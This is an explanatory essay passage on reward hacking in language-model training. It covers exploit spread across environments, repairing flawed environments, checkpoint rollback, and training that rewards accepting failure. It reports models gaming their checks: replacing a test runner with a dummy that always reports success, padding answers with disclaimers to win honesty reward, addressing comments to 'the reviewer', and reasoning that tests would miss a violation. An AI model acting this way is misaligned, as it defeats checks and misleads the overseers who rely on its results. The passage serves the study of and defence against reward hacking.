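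This seems to conflict with the large grader gap in Redwood's version of GPT-OSS. But Højmark and colleagues' documents describe the grader's preferences, while the maze requires the model to discover them. A model may readily follow preferences it has been given without trying to discover them itself. Such a model would be reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues' measure, but it wouldn't be very good at finding new exploits.

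Researchers disagree about whether a greater variety of exploits makes general reward-seeking more likely. Golechha and colleagues suspect it does, because a model can memorize three exploits, but if there are hundreds, a general method of finding them may be easier to learn. Yudelson and Ivanov raise the opposite possibility, that a few repeated exploits teach a model to see itself as a cheat, while a wide variety only teaches it many separate techniques. They aren't confident in this explanation, and Anthropic's result with 80 environments counts against it, although the models and training methods also differed.

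A larger run might even reduce a model's need to work out how each task is graded, because the model could find one exploit that works on every task. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one environment to rule out such an exploit, but both models found one by replacing the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. It didn't become the most common exploit, but Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer run.

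Yudelson and Ivanov also say that their training may have been too short or too poorly tuned to produce a stronger drive. Negative results like theirs may be more common than the literature suggests. A commenter on their study knew of several unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment by teaching reward hacking, and all had failed.

None of these studies varied rollout volume and measured reward-seeking at each level. To do so, researchers could train copies of one model for different lengths of time, some on one flawed environment and some on many, and then measure the grader gap in each. Comparing runs of equal length would show the effect of having more exploits to find, while comparing runs on the same environments would show the effect of volume.

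### What repair and rollback change

Developers usually try to contain a known exploit. Anthropic's automated system reviews environments before and during training, and people decide what to do about the ones it flags. During the April freeze, the company rebuilt this process and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before it returned to training. Some flawed environments still stayed in use too long because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

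After a developer repairs an environment, running more rollouts no longer makes its exploits more likely to spread, because they are no longer rewarded and honest solutions can displace them. The repair does not affect exploits that work only in other environments. If a run has 100 flawed environments with 5,000 rollouts each and the developer repairs 90 of them, each exploit in the remaining ten is as likely to spread as before.

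Reward-seeking might be a habit that every flawed environment rewards. If so, repairing 90% of those environments would remove 90% of its successful groups. On the curve fitted to the puzzle runs, a small chance of takeoff would then fall about 32-fold, but a tenfold increase in rollout volume would restore it. For such a habit, repairs keep the risk down only if the share of flawed environments falls at least as fast as rollout volume grows.

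Repairs also don't remove what the model has already learned, which is probably why Beigi and colleagues' model returned to hacking so quickly once they restored the flawed tests. A model that has become reward-seeking could look honest after a repair simply because honesty now earns the most reward.

Rolling back to an early enough checkpoint can remove what the model has learned. Before the February rollback, Claude Mythos Preview had learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. It had also started writing comments to "the reviewer" in environments that mentioned one, and its stray comments elsewhere look like a small case of the spread that the argument predicts.

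A checkpoint can appear free of an exploit that training has already made much more common. Under the plain policy gradient, an exploit that starts at 1 in 100,000 rollouts still appears in only about 1 in 1,000 when 99% of the time to takeoff has passed. A few hundred rollouts from that checkpoint would probably not contain it. If the developer resumed training there without fixing the flaw, the exploit would take over in about a hundredth of the original time. Anthropic rolled training back three days and also changed the environments, which avoids this problem for the flaws it found.

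Developers can also add environments that reward models for not exploiting the reward. Anthropic takes an ordinary task, makes it impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This reverses the incentive on impossible tasks, where rare exploits are most likely to spread.

Anthropic tested the effect on biased reasoning, its term for a model interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. It trained a version of Claude Mythos 5 with more of these environments, starting from a checkpoint midway through the model's training. The average score, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, improved from about 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8. The released model, which had not been trained on them, scored 4.1.

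Milder forms of biased reasoning also appeared during training, and many concerned the grader. In 42% of the episodes that Anthropic flagged for Mythos 5, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. But the share of episodes with any biased reasoning fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training, and in Claude Opus 5 it was 2.7% at both points. So this kind of reasoning did not become more common with more training, at least in these monitored runs. In contrast, sensitivity to the grader grew in the o3 run, which had no safety training. Safety training may not explain the difference, however, because the two companies measured different things.

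The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are also far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Repairs and alignment training may have made these models less reward-seeking, or the models may have learned which kinds of cheating their graders now catch. Measuring the grader gap in these models would help tell the two explanations apart.
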